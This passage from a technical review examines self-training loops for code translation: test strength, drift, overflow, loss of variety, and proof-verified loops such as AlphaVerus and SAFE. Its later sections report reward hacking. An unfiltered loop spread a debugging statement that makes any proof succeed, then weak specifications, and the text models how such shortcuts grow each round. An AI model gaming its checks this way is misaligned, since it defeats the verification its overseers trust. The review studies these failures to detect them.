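Ke and colleagues blame the incorrect data for the decline, but the amount of training may also have contributed. If the unfiltered version followed MuSL's schedule, which adds one pass through the data each round, then by the end of round three it had trained on each target six times and processed about 261,000 examples, compared with 38,000 for full MuSL. Ke and colleagues don't report a version trained on a random sample of translations, equal in number to those that passed the tests, which would separate the two causes.

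### TransCoder-ST without the mutation threshold

Rozière and colleagues removed a different part of the check, the rule that a test suite must catch more than 90% of planted faults, but still ran the EvoSuite tests. The versions with and without this rule both used online training and started with an empty cache. The scores are CA@1 with greedy decoding.

| Direction | With the threshold | Without it | Change |
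|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 64.9% | 64.0% | −0.9 |
| C++ to Python | 51.6% | 50.1% | −1.5 |
| Java to C++ | 82.4% | 82.6% | +0.2 |
| Java to Python | 62.4% | 60.9% | −1.5 |
| Python to C++ | 46.6% | 47.4% | +0.8 |
| Python to Java | 52.6% | 47.0% | −5.6 |
| Average | 60.1% | 58.7% | −1.4 |

Rozière and colleagues attribute the lower average to lower-quality training data. But two-thirds of the loss comes from Python to Java, where the model got about 27 fewer functions right out of 481. The other directions lost 0.6 points on average. The Python-to-Java score had also moved by three to four points between offline rounds that used the same threshold, so one pair of runs isn't enough to show that the weaker check caused the whole drop.

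The results by translation direction also give the explanation little support. Wrong translations should do the most harm when they are the training targets, as they are for translation into Python and C++. But the largest loss came in a direction where the target is original Java, and both directions into C++ improved slightly.

The original models averaged 52.2% with greedy decoding, so about four-fifths of the gain remained without the threshold. This is surprising, since most of the test suites had scored below it, many with a score of 0. It may partly be because even those suites can reject translations that crash or don't compile. Dropping the threshold also admitted more functions, which may have made up for some of the errors. The scores again come from the best checkpoints, so they would not reveal a later decline.

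### BootTrans with fewer tests

Wu and colleagues varied the number of tests rather than their quality. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B twice, once with a random half of each program's roughly eight tests (about four) and once with a random quarter (about two). The table gives CA@1 on HumanEval-X, with the change in the number of correct programs in brackets.

| Direction | All tests | Half | A quarter |
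|---|---|---|---|
| Python to Java | 73.78% | 74.39% (+1) | 73.17% (−1) |
| Python to C++ | 60.37% | 65.85% (+9) | 59.15% (−2) |
| Java to Python | 87.20% | 84.15% (−5) | 83.54% (−6) |
| Java to C++ | 70.73% | 72.56% (+3) | 70.12% (−1) |
| C++ to Java | 77.44% | 72.56% (−8) | 75.00% (−4) |
| C++ to Python | 78.66% | 78.66% (0) | 75.00% (−6) |
| Average | 74.70% | 74.70% (0) | 72.66% (−20) |

When the check uses half the tests, the model gains as many programs as it loses, so it still translates 735 of the 984 correctly, the same as with all the tests. With a quarter of the tests, it translates 20 fewer correctly but keeps about 80% of the improvement over the untrained model's 64.33%.

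Wu and colleagues suggest that using half the tests acts as a natural regulariser, which keeps the training from going to extremes. Easier tests can make BootTrans's language weights less extreme. For example, if six Java translations pass and easier tests raise the number of passing C++ translations from one to three, the weight of C++ falls from 0.86 to 0.67. Wu and colleagues argue that less extreme weights lead to more balanced performance.

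The scores do become more balanced with half the tests, as the gap between the best and worst directions shrinks from 26.8 points to 18.3. But with a quarter of the tests, which should even out the weights further, the gap widens to 24.4. Wu and colleagues don't report how the weights changed or include a run with half the tests and no weighting, which would show whether the weights matter here.

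Redundant tests are a simpler explanation. The effect of removing tests depends on how many of the original eight expose the error. The table gives the chance that a random selection contains none of the tests that expose it.

| Tests that expose the error | Missed with four tests | Missed with two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 of 8 | 7% | 36% |
| 6 of 8 | 0% | 4% |

If most wrong translations fail at least three tests, four tests will catch nearly all of them and two tests will miss a noticeable share. That would produce the averages Wu and colleagues found, even if weaker tests had no benefit.

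Noise could also explain the individual changes. Each direction has 164 problems, so the difference between two independent scores near 70% has a standard error of about five points. The gain of nine programs in Python to C++ and the loss of eight in C++ to Java are each about one standard error. The overall loss with a quarter of the tests is also about one standard error, but it is somewhat more convincing because all six directions fell.

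HumanEval-X may also miss some of the harm. It has few tests per problem, so an error that only a very thorough suite would expose can pass both in training and in the final evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that four tests raised this score about as much as eight, but it doesn't show that four are enough to ensure correct translations.

### Credit for partly correct translations

Partial credit can also make a reward more lenient without changing the tests. In CodePivot, generous partial credit raised pass@1 about four points above an all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues also tried a reward that gave little credit for a partial pass. Pass@1 was then 60.89%, within half a point of the results with the all-or-nothing reward and with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. These three scores are too close to rank on 900 tasks, so most of the evidence for leniency comes from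 the generous reward.

This is compatible with the case for strong tests, because a weak test suite gives a wrong translation the same reward as a correct one, while partial credit still gives the most to translations that pass everything. But partial credit does reinforce some translations that the tests have shown to be wrong. For example, if one of eight translations passes every test, another passes half and six pass none, an all-or-nothing reward gives the one that passes half an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six failures. With a reward of 0.76 for passing half the tests, its advantage is +1.40, so training makes it more likely.

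Rewarding code for the share of tests it passes could help a model that rarely passes every test, but it could also train a stronger model to produce code that is only nearly correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), which studies writing programs from descriptions, calls such rewards "helpful yet misleading".

### Evidence from writing programs

More direct comparisons of strong and weak tests come from another task, writing programs from descriptions. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) built tests for programming-contest problems in *HARDTESTGEN* and compared them with those of TACO, an existing collection. They checked both against the contest sites' official verdicts. The table gives the purity of the kept data, which is the share of accepted programs that were correct.

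| Program writer | TACO, easiest | TACO, hardest | New tests, easiest | New tests, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96% | 18% | 95% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93% | 34% | 93% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 63% | 99% | 82% |

These measurements support the earlier calculation that purity falls on hard programs even when the tests are equally strict. Purity also depends on the model that writes the code. On the hardest problems, with the same TACO tests, purity was 18% for the weakest model and 63% for the strongest. A self-training loop should therefore get cleaner data on a given program as its model improves, but it also starts to accept harder programs, for which purity is lower.

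He and colleagues then used each set of tests to train Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on the same roughly 5,000 problems. They scored the resulting models on 105 separate problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning, new tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | 34.00% | 54.92% |
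| Fine-tuning on random answers | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests slightly lowered pass@1, while training with the new tests raised both pass@1 and pass@10. The difference is clearest in pass@10, where the model trained with the new tests solved about eight more problems. The new tests also reject fewer correct programs. They accepted 92% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while TACO's tests accepted 79%. The improvement could therefore come from fewer false acceptances, fewer false rejections or both.

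The fine-tuning rows provide the control that MuSL's comparison lacks, because all three training sets have one answer for each of the same 4,989 problems. The model wrote all the answers, and the new tests sorted them into right and wrong. Training on correct answers gave higher scores than training on wrong ones, by two points on pass@1 and five on pass@10, but pass@1 was still lower than before fine-tuning. The random set, a mixture of right and wrong answers, scored below both other sets on pass@1, so differences of a point or two here are probably noise.

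How the new tests were built matters for loops like MuSL, where a language model writes the inputs directly. When He and colleagues used only inputs written this way, an average of 42% of the accepted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs were correct. Adding inputs from small generator programs, which the language model also wrote, raised this to 65%. The full method reached 79% by also having the model describe plausible wrong solutions and write generators for inputs that would make them fail. A translation loop could similarly prompt the model for inputs on which Java's and Python's division differ.

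But the benefit may be smaller in translation. Slowness caused 30% of the failures among the three language models' wrong programs, and large inputs often expose slow programs. A translation usually copies the original's algorithm, so it is less likely to fail for being too slow.

Two other experiments on writing programs changed the tests used in reinforcement learning. *CodeContests+* (2025) found that better tests helped a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on contest problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) fixed its analysis plan in advance and compared about three tests per task with roughly a hundred automatically generated ones. It describes the average effect on held-out problems as bounded, which suggests that even a very large increase in the number of tests has a limited effect.

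*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also points out that false accepts are systematic rather than random. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so generating more attempts doesn't average out the error. In a translation loop that keeps the same tests, a wrong translation that passes in one round will pass again whenever the model writes it.

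## Drift towards the tester's inputs and away from ordinary code

Rozière and colleagues blame the fall in TransCoder-ST's fourth-round score on translations that copy Java too closely. In their main example, the translation of a factorial function passes every training test but fails the benchmark's tests, and it isn't obvious which set of tests is right.

### The factorial example

The Java function returns 1 if its input n is less than 2, and otherwise multiplies n by the factorial of n − 1. Most programmers would translate it into Python line by line. The two versions agree up to n = 12 and disagree on every larger input, because Java keeps only the last 32 bits of a product while Python's integers grow as needed.

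| n | Java | Ordinary Python | Python with `np.int32` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 479,001,600 | 479,001,600 |
| 13 | 1,932,053,504 | 6,227,020,800 | 1,932,053,504 |
| 17 | −288,522,240 | 355,687,428,096,000 | −288,522,240 |
| 34 | 0 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0 |

The last column is for the translation that passed the training tests. It first converts n to `np.int32`, a 32-bit integer type from the numerical library NumPy, so it overflows exactly as Java does.

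EvoSuite's cap on the size of its inputs hardly helps with factorial, because 12 is the largest integer whose factorial fits in 32 bits. If even one test uses a larger input, an ordinary Python translation fails that test, and only a translation that reproduces the 32-bit overflow can enter the training data.

The benchmark's reference solution, by contrast, is ordinary Python, and some of its test inputs also cause overflow in Java. On those inputs, a Python function must return the full number to pass the benchmark and the truncated one to pass EvoSuite's tests, so no function can pass both.

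### Whether overflow explains the fourth round

The explanation fits the largest losses, the eight-point falls in the two directions that translate into Python. It fits the four-point fall from Java to C++ less well, because a C++ `int` usually overflows just as Java's does. An ordinary C++ translation therefore already matches Java, and the model has nothing unusual to learn. Something else probably caused that fall, which is about 19 functions.

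The overflow tests were there from the start, yet Java to Python improved in each of the first three rounds, perhaps because the use of `np.int32` spread slowly. For a function whose tests never overflow, the ordinary translation and the `np.int32` version both pass, and the loop keeps whichever the model ranks higher. Once enough `np.int32` code is in the training data, the model may rank it higher everywhere. The kept translations would then change while their number barely grew, which matches the 3% growth in Java and Python pairs that round. But this is a guess, because Rozière and colleagues don't describe how the kept translations changed.

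The online version was trained with the same kind of tests and still had the best Java to Python score. This is only weak evidence that overflow tests don't always do harm, because its published scores come from checkpoints chosen on GeeksforGeeks functions.

Overflow is a plausible cause of part of the fall in Java-to-Python results, but its share is unknown. Rozière and colleagues give two examples, the factorial and the integer power function described earlier, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of affected functions. To explain the whole fall, overflow would have to account for a net loss of 38 benchmark functions. That is possible, since GeeksforGeeks has many exercises on factorials, powers and sequences. Scoring the third- and fourth-round models again without the overflowing inputs would show how much of the fall overflow explains.

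### More faithful or less useful

On one reading, the model became more faithful, and the benchmark penalised it for improving. A correct translation returns the same result as the original for every input the original accepts, and Java defines what happens on overflow, so −288,522,240 is the right answer for 17. Some programs depend on overflow. Java computes a string's hash code by repeatedly multiplying by 31 and letting the result overflow, and a Python version with unlimited integers would give different codes for most long strings.

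On the other reading, the model became less useful. A correct translation has to match the original only on the inputs the original author had in mind, here 0 to 12, and should otherwise be code a Python programmer would write. The `np.int32` version needs an extra library and returns a wrong factorial for 13 without an error. Rozière and colleagues call such translations "more rigorous but also less natural".

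The second reading doesn't fully support the benchmark either. The two translations agree on inputs from 0 to 12, so both would pass tests limited to those inputs. The `np.int32` version fails only because the benchmark also tests inputs outside that range and requires Python's answer.

The code alone doesn't show whether its owner would want a translation to preserve integer overflow. A hash function and a factorial both multiply in a loop, but overflow is essential to the hash function and a bug in the factorial. A self-training pipeline could avoid this conflict by running each Java function a second time with arithmetic that reports overflow, and dropping the tests that trigger it. It would then accept faulty translations of hash functions, so someone would have to decide whether to keep those tests.

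A model can drift in three ways. It can learn behaviour that matters only to the tests, as in the factorial example. It can be wrong on inputs that the tester never tries. It can also change in ways that no test measures, such as style and speed.

### Wrong on inputs that the tester never tries

Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, give a clear case from scientific computing, although their models were not in a self-training loop. They had three fine-tuned models translate 16 programs from CUDA to OpenMP, a parallel programming standard that isn't tied to Nvidia's chips. One program simulates neurons that must rest after firing. A translation left out the line that counts down the rest period, yet its output matched the original's on three inputs supplied by the program's developers.

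Those inputs simulated up to 500,000 neurons but at most 50 time steps. The missing line matters only after a neuron has fired, so longer runs would probably have been a better test than more neurons. Ludwig and colleagues found the fault by trying many other inputs. For this program, every translation in one set compiled, but none was correct.

BootTrans, the reinforcement learning loop for Python, Java and C++, offers an example from a model trained on its own translations. The source is a C++ function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which keeps replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B copied the remainder operator `%` and got the translation right. After training, it wrote

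`a, b = divmod(a, b)`

Python's `divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder, so the new `a` is the quotient, but the algorithm needs the old value of `b`. For 49 and 14, the function works through the pairs 3 and 7, then 2 and 1, then 2 and 0, and returns 2 instead of 7.

But the faulty function sometimes returns the correct answer, such as 5 for 15 and 10, or 12 for 144 and 60. It would pass a test suite with only these two pairs, and the loop would then train the model to use `divmod` this way more often.

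Wu and colleagues interpret the case as a side effect of the model's search for more idiomatic Python. That may be right, but it is a single example, and the benchmark caught the error. The example shows that training can replace a correct literal translation with a wrong idiomatic one, but not that lenient tests were the reason, because they don't report whether any similar translation passed the training tests.

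The share of kept translations that are wrong in each round would show this kind of drift directly, but none of the translation loops reports it. Dristi and Dwyer measured something close for Python rewrites, using models that were not being retrained. The share of rewrites that changed a program's behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. If the tests miss a constant fifth of these, a better model puts fewer errors into its training data. A loop could still get worse if training taught the model to make the errors that the tests miss.

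### Changes that no test measures

A translation that passes its tests can still be slow. *TRACE* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 tasks in C++, Java and Python, using inputs large enough to reveal slow code. It found that 23.5% of the correct translations were markedly inefficient, and two-thirds of these used a construct that suits the source language better than the target. The model with the most correct translations produced code of only average speed.

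In *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace much of the problem to models copying the structure of the source. Copying reduces the risk of errors, but it carries over any inefficiency and leaves fast built-in functions of the target language unused. When they scaled up an earlier system, designed to preserve the source's structure, from 3 to 7 billion parameters, correctness rose from 82.0% to 84.6%, but the average running time fell only from 744 to 731 milliseconds.

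They also compared sets of training data, which is more relevant to self-training. They had larger models translate programs from coding sites, discarded the translations that failed tests, and used further editing to produce successive versions, each at least 10% faster than the last. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the initial correct translations produced code that ran in 860 milliseconds on average, compared with 448 milliseconds for the full method, which also trains on the faster versions.

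The initial translations resemble what a pass-or-fail loop collects, so such a loop probably produces code that is much slower than it could be. How much slower is less certain, because the comparison deliberately used source programs containing inefficient code and counted each wrong translation as taking the slowest reference time, which mixes errors into the average. Zhang and colleagues also trained their model only once, so the result doesn't show whether code gets slower from round to round. In BootTrans, a translation that times out gets no reward, but running faster within the time limit doesn't increase the reward.

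The one count of drift in style is of C++ templates. Python code doesn't state the types of its variables, so a model translating it into C++ has to guess them, and a wrong guess can fail the tests. A template leaves the type open until another part of the program calls the function. Rozière and colleagues found that templates passed more often and therefore entered the training data more often. They also found that their longest-trained online model wrote templates three times as often.

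They describe the templates as more general solutions, but one of their own examples shows a drawback. The function estimates eˣ by adding up n terms, and its template also uses the type of x for the running total. If a caller passes the whole numbers n = 10 and x = 1, every division drops its fraction and the function prints 2 instead of about 2.718. The original TransCoder had declared x as a decimal number, which gives the right answer for the same call. The form that the tests favoured is more flexible, but it gives some callers wrong answers.

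There is even less evidence on readability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail reward may miss readability, maintainability and idiomatic style. Rozière and colleagues suggest adding a linter, which flags poor style, to the check. Neither group compared style across rounds or had people rate the translations.

### Loss of variety

Self-training can also narrow what a model writes, because translations of easy programs pass more often than translations of hard ones. Suppose the model writes 20 translations of each program, and 90% pass for an easy program but only 10% for a hard one. Keeping every passing translation gives 18 examples from the easy program and two from the hard one. Keeping only one per program, as TransCoder-ST does, largely removes this imbalance, because the hard program has an 88% chance of at least one pass. Programs that never pass are still left out,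 and in MuSL's fourth round, programs that didn't pass still made up three-quarters of the collection.

Self-training benefits from varied translations even if each user needs only one. The next round can use only translations the model has written, and 20 nearly identical answers to a hard program are unlikely to include a correct one.

None of the translation loops measured variety round by round. The nearest evidence comes from TransCoder-ST, which ended up fitting a few of its own examples when trained without its cache. The best measurements come from other tasks. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters over several rounds on mathematics, common-sense questions and short Python programs. Pass@1 generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. They also drew 50 answers per problem from one of the models,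 Mistral-7B, in each round and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations used. All three measures fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect answers.

They also tested the mathematics models on harder algebra problems, sorted into five difficulty levels. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened with every training method. The first model, given up to 64 attempts, could already solve nearly all the problems that the later models newly got right. On Python programs, repeated supervised fine-tuning improved two of the models by only 0.6 points and the third by 2.4. These results make a similar narrowing in translation plausible, but the models are old and the training set had only 374 Python problems.

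Two other papers from that year, both on reasoning problems, propose remedies. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) uses "tail narrowing" to mean that hard problems drop out of the training data. Drawing more samples for these problems takes a lot of compute and still often fails, so the method gives the model hints, such as the opening steps of a solution. For translation, the equivalent would be to supply part of a correct translation, but few collections include correct translations. *B-STaR* (2024) found that the best balance between varied answers and strict selection shifts during training. Every round, it therefore resets how randomly the model samples and how high an answer must score to be kept, using 600 mathematics problems to choose the settings.

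Self-training doesn't always narrow a model's output. In *Formal Disco* (2026), a model writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and the training process is designed to vary four features of the programs, including function size and loop pattern. Variety in those features rose across rounds. This doesn't show that the programs became more varied in other ways, because success was measured on the same features the process was designed to vary.

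Variety in a translation loop should be measured only among correct translations, because a model that stops making many different mistakes also becomes less varied overall, and that is an improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) first discards the outputs that fail, then compares the syntax trees of the rest. A syntax tree represents how the parts of a program fit together, so two programs that differ only in layout count as the same.

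### How to detect drift

A score from inside the loop can't reveal drift. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) show this in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, an experiment on writing programs. They retrained four models for five rounds on code the models had written, without testing the code's behaviour. When a model judged its own programs, the scores it gave them rose while its benchmark results fell. Rejecting code that failed to compile didn't prevent the decline either. With that filter, the share of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved in one benchmark fell from 37.2% to 9.8%. When the loop kept everything, it fell to 4.3%.

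The basic safeguard is to score the model after every round on a fixed set of tests from another source. This works best if people wrote the reference programs, because otherwise it can't catch code that passes the tester's checks but looks odd to a programmer. The table shows what each of the four main loops did.

| Study | Separate tests | Scored each round | New training inputs each round |
|---|---|---|---|
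| Rozière and colleagues | GeeksforGeeks functions | Yes, offline version | No |
| Ke and colleagues | GPT-4 tests | Yes | Yes, from the retrained Tester |
| Wu and colleagues | HumanEval-X and GeeksforGeeks functions | Final model only | No |
| Yuki and colleagues | HumanEval-X++ and CodeScope | Final model only | No |

CodeScope's tests are separate from the training data, but Yuki and colleagues made the HumanEval-X++ tests with the same conversion rules as the training tests. The HumanEval-X++ tests may therefore miss the same faults as the training tests.

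Using new inputs each round makes it harder for the same wrong translation to keep passing. Suppose a fault shows up on one input in ten. Five random inputs miss it 59% of the time, and if they do, a loop that reuses them will miss it in every round. With five new inputs per round, the chance of missing it four times in a row falls to 12%. But this works only if the tester sometimes produces inputs that expose the fault, and MuSL's Tester, which learns from its own earlier tests, may keep missing the same unusual cases.

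Differential fuzzing, which Dristi and Dwyer used on Python rewrites, searches much further by comparing the two programs on thousands of generated inputs. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses it, with a fixed time limit, to check translations from C to Rust. Inputs that expose a difference go back to the model so it can try again. The fuzzer ignores crashes that also occur in the C program, so that invalid inputs aren't counted as translation errors.

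Ludwig and colleagues also check the translator itself by making harmless changes to the source, such as adding unused variables, and having the model translate it again. They found the neuron error by adding two unused variables just before the line that counts down the rest period. The model removed that line along with the variables. A self-training loop could run the same check each round to see whether the model copes only with code that looks like its training data.

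Fuzzing can also reinforce the overflow habit. Unless someone limits n to 12, it marks the ordinary Python factorial as wrong and the `np.int32` version as right. Dristi and Dwyer reduce this risk by using a description of each program's valid inputs when they fuzz it. They took these descriptions from an earlier project, in which GPT-4 proposed them and people checked them.

None of the four loops fuzzed the translations it kept, although fuzzing a sample would be enough to detect a rise in the error rate. Testing 500 kept pairs on 1,000 inputs each takes half a million runs of the original programs and half a million of their translations. If 5% of the pairs were wrong, the standard error would be about one percentage point, so a doubling of the error rate between rounds would be easy to see. Timing and linting the same sample would track speed and some aspects of style, but people would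 still have to judge whether the code reads naturally.

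## Loops checked by a proof verifier instead of tests

Some training loops replace the tests with a proof verifier, a program that accepts code only if it can prove the code correct for all valid inputs, including those a fuzzer would never reach. This can rule out one form of drift, wrong behaviour on untested inputs, but only if the formal definition of "correct" is right. In a translation loop the model usually writes that definition too, and models have learned to exploit definitions that are easy to satisfy.

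### Specification, implementation and proof

Formally verified code has three parts. The specification defines what the program must do, using preconditions that limit the inputs and postconditions that describe the result. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is a set of hints that help the verifier check that the implementation meets the specification, such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Dafny, a language built for verification, is over a decade old, while the newer Verus verifies Rust programs. Both turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver.

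In the averaging example, two tests missed a rounding error on negative sums. A specification could require the result r to satisfy 2r ≤ a + b ≤ 2r + 1, which means rounding down. A version that rounds towards zero returns −1 for the inputs −3 and 0, which violates the specification because −2 ≤ −3 is false. The verifier rejects this version without running it on those inputs, because the condition does not hold for all a and b and so cannot be proved.

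*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a verifier sound if it never accepts an incorrect program. Verus is sound relative to the specification if Verus and its solver have no bugs. By Rice's theorem, no sound verifier for a general-purpose language can also accept every correct program. A proof-checked loop therefore discards correct programs when the model can't write good enough hints for the verifier.

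Proofs are also harder to produce in some languages than in others. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that language models together solved 82.2% of its tasks in Dafny but 44.2% in Verus. One likely reason is that Verus code uses Rust's machine integers, so the proof must rule out overflow. A Verus version of the factorial function with a 32-bit result would need a precondition limiting n to at most 12. To pass the verifier, the translation must therefore state which inputs are valid, which the EvoSuite tests did not specify.

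### The unchecked specification

When a model translates a Dafny program into Verus, it translates the specification as well. The verifier checks the new code against the new specification, but doesn't check that specification against the original. Suppose the translated specification for averaging a and b requires only that the result lie between them, inclusive. Both ways of rounding then pass, and so does a program that returns a. Preconditions can cause the same problem. Limiting n to at most 12 is sensible for a 32-bit factorial, but limiting it to 0 would let a program that always returns 1 pass.

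*VERT* (2024), the system behind the hexagonal-number error described earlier, avoids translated specifications by comparing the model's Rust directly with Rust compiled from the same source. It uses generated tests and bounded model checking, which follows each loop only up to a fixed number of repetitions and can miss differences that appear after that.

### How AlphaVerus translates and filters

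*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) translates Dafny into Verus over several rounds, each with three stages. Verus had fewer than ten public code repositories at the time, far too few to train a model on. The system began with Llama 3.1 70B, a guide to Verus syntax and five example programs.

1. In exploration, the model writes 256 translations of each Dafny program, guided by examples in its prompt. Translations that verify go straight to the critique stage. If none do, those with valid syntax go to repair.
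2. In repair, the model revises whole programs using the verifier's error messages. The revisions form a tree, up to eight levels deep, and the search favours the branches with the highest scores.
3. In critique, three filters look for translations that verify without doing the job. Fixed rules reject language features that bypass the proof. The model also compares each translation with its Dafny original, and separately tries to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program verifies, the specification is too weak and AlphaVerus discards the translation.

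The repair score is

s = (V − 0.1E − 0.03W) / (V + U),

where V and U are the numbers of verified and unverified functions, E is the number of errors and W the number of warnings. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores 1.9/3, or 0.63.

AlphaVerus uses accepted translations as examples in the next round's prompts. It does not update the model's weights, so it is not self-training in the sense used so far, and its results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. In both methods, accepted output influences what the model writes next.

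The source programs came from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs. Aggarwal and colleagues removed those that verified without hints, which left 562. The share translated rose steadily over the rounds to about 45%, and the final collection contains 247 translations. That success rate depends on the critique stage as well as the verifier, because only the critique stage checks whether a specification matches the original.

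They then tested whether the translations helped models write verified code from human-written specifications. The table gives the share of tasks solved within 256 attempts.

| Method | HumanEval (85 functions) | MBPP (78 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B with a few examples | 11.8% | 26.9% |
| With AlphaVerus's translations as examples | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| With tree-search repair as well | 32.9% | 65.7% |

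Most of the gain came from the examples. On HumanEval, the share of functions solved within 32 attempts kept rising over the translation rounds, while the share solved within 256 attempts levelled off. Later rounds therefore seem mainly to have made the model more reliable on functions it could already solve with enough attempts, much as in the later rounds of TransCoder-ST.

### What happened without the critique stage

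Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 programs without the critique stage. The number of accepted translations became large, mostly because of a debugging statement that makes any proof succeed. An early accepted translation contained this statement and became an example for later prompts, and the model copied the statement until all its programs contained it. Meanwhile, the number of correct translations levelled off.

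After that statement was blocked, the model used subtler shortcuts, including specifications with small gaps, translations with almost no content, and other rarely used debugging features. Rules that block known language features don't catch weak specifications, which use only permitted code. Detecting them requires judging what the original program was meant to do, and AlphaVerus uses a language model for this.

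### Why a rare false accept spreads

A shortcut can spread even if the model has no tendency to look for one, because it passes more often than honest work. Suppose a share s of the model's attempts use a shortcut that passes with probability q, while honest attempts pass with probability p. The share of shortcuts among the accepted programs is then

s′ = sq / (sq + (1 − s)p).

The earlier purity calculation also applies to a single kind of error, such as this shortcut. If the next model uses the shortcut as often as it appears in the accepted data, the odds of a shortcut, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of q/p every round, where q is the pass rate of shortcuts and p is the pass rate of honest attempts. If the shortcut always passes and honest attempts pass 10% of the time, the odds grow tenfold each round. A shortcut that starts in one attempt in a thousand then rises to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%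 of attempts over four rounds. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, its share would still be below 0.2% after four rounds.

A shortcut is most dangerous when the task is hard and the shortcut works everywhere. The rounding error in the averaging function can spread only among programs that divide, and only where the tests miss it, whereas a statement that makes any proof succeed works on every program, including those the model can't translate correctly.

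Reusing output in prompts can speed this up further. If each prompt shows five examples chosen at random from a pool of 20, one bad example appears in a quarter of prompts. When each program gets several prompts and needs only one success, most programs will get at least a few candidates influenced by the bad example. In fine-tuning, one bad example among thousands has less influence at first, but the same selection is repeated every round.

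*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested planted errors of this kind in reinforcement learning. One error made the check accept wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. When the check accepted these answers every time, training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model did not exploit the error, and training was close to normal. The calculation suggests that this is because, once honest answers pass more than half the time, training begins to favor them over a shortcut that passes only half the time.

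### SAFE, a loop that does fine-tune

*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFE, which uses the same verifier in a loop that updates the model's weights. The model adds proofs to existing Rust programs instead of translating them. The programs had no specifications, so the loop had to produce those first.

GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 small programs into the part of Rust that Verus supports, and drafted the first specifications. A fine-tuned model then generated more, and SAFE filtered them with about three tests per program, each pairing an input with its correct output. A specification had to accept at least 80% of these pairs, and reject at least 60% of the same pairs with the output changed to a random wrong value. Two rounds produced 19,017 specifications.

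The second threshold resembles a mutation score and has a similar weakness. For the averaging function, a random wrong output is usually far outside the range of the inputs, so the weak specification that accepts anything between a and b would reject most such outputs and pass the filter. Chen, Lu and colleagues deliberately accept some incompleteness, because a specification that fully defines the result may be too hard for an early model to prove. They wanted to exclude only specifications so weak that a model learns nothing from proving them, such as one where a binary search only has to return a non-negative number.

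Three rounds of proof writing followed. GPT-4o ran continuously for a month to produce the first proofs. DeepSeekCoder, with 33 billion parameters, then trained on verified proofs from earlier rounds and on failed proofs paired with their error messages and later corrections. The table shows the share of 139 programs that each version could prove correct against human-written specifications.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, each with ten repairs |
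|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 25.90% | 41.01% | Not reported |
| Round 1 | 32.37% | 41.73% | 41.73% |
| Round 2 | 42.45% | 49.64% | 65.47% |
| Round 3 | 43.17% | 53.96% | 70.50% |

The second round increased the number of programs the model proved on its first attempt by 14, and the third increased it by only one. With ten attempts per program, the third round still added six. Performance did not decline in the later rounds, but Chen, Lu and colleagues stopped after three because the gains were shrinking.

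They also measured the effect of weak specifications by repeating the third round of training with the newest proofs taken from a random sample of specifications instead of the filtered ones. First-attempt accuracy was 30.22%, below the 42.45% of the second-round model that this training started from, even though every proof in the data had passed the verifier. Of the 18 programs lost compared with the normal third round, 16 came from a group of 38 tasks taken from a software-verification contest. The two runs used equal numbers of specifications but not necessarily equal numbers of proofs, which may account for part of the difference.

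### Loops since 2025

These experiments used models that are now old. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) had verified 725 of DafnyBench's 782 programs by having a model repair its own proofs. That task keeps the given Dafny specification, so it avoids the hardest part of translation. *AxDafny* also found that verification success and runtime test performance measure different aspects of generated code.

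Wilf and colleagues, who include members of the AlphaVerus team, built a loop that updates model weights. One model proposes new Verus specifications, and another, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, writes code and proofs to meet them. After each round, they fine-tune on the verified solutions, starting again from the original model. Because the programs are not translated from existing code, a weak specification makes the task easier but cannot let a wrong translation pass.

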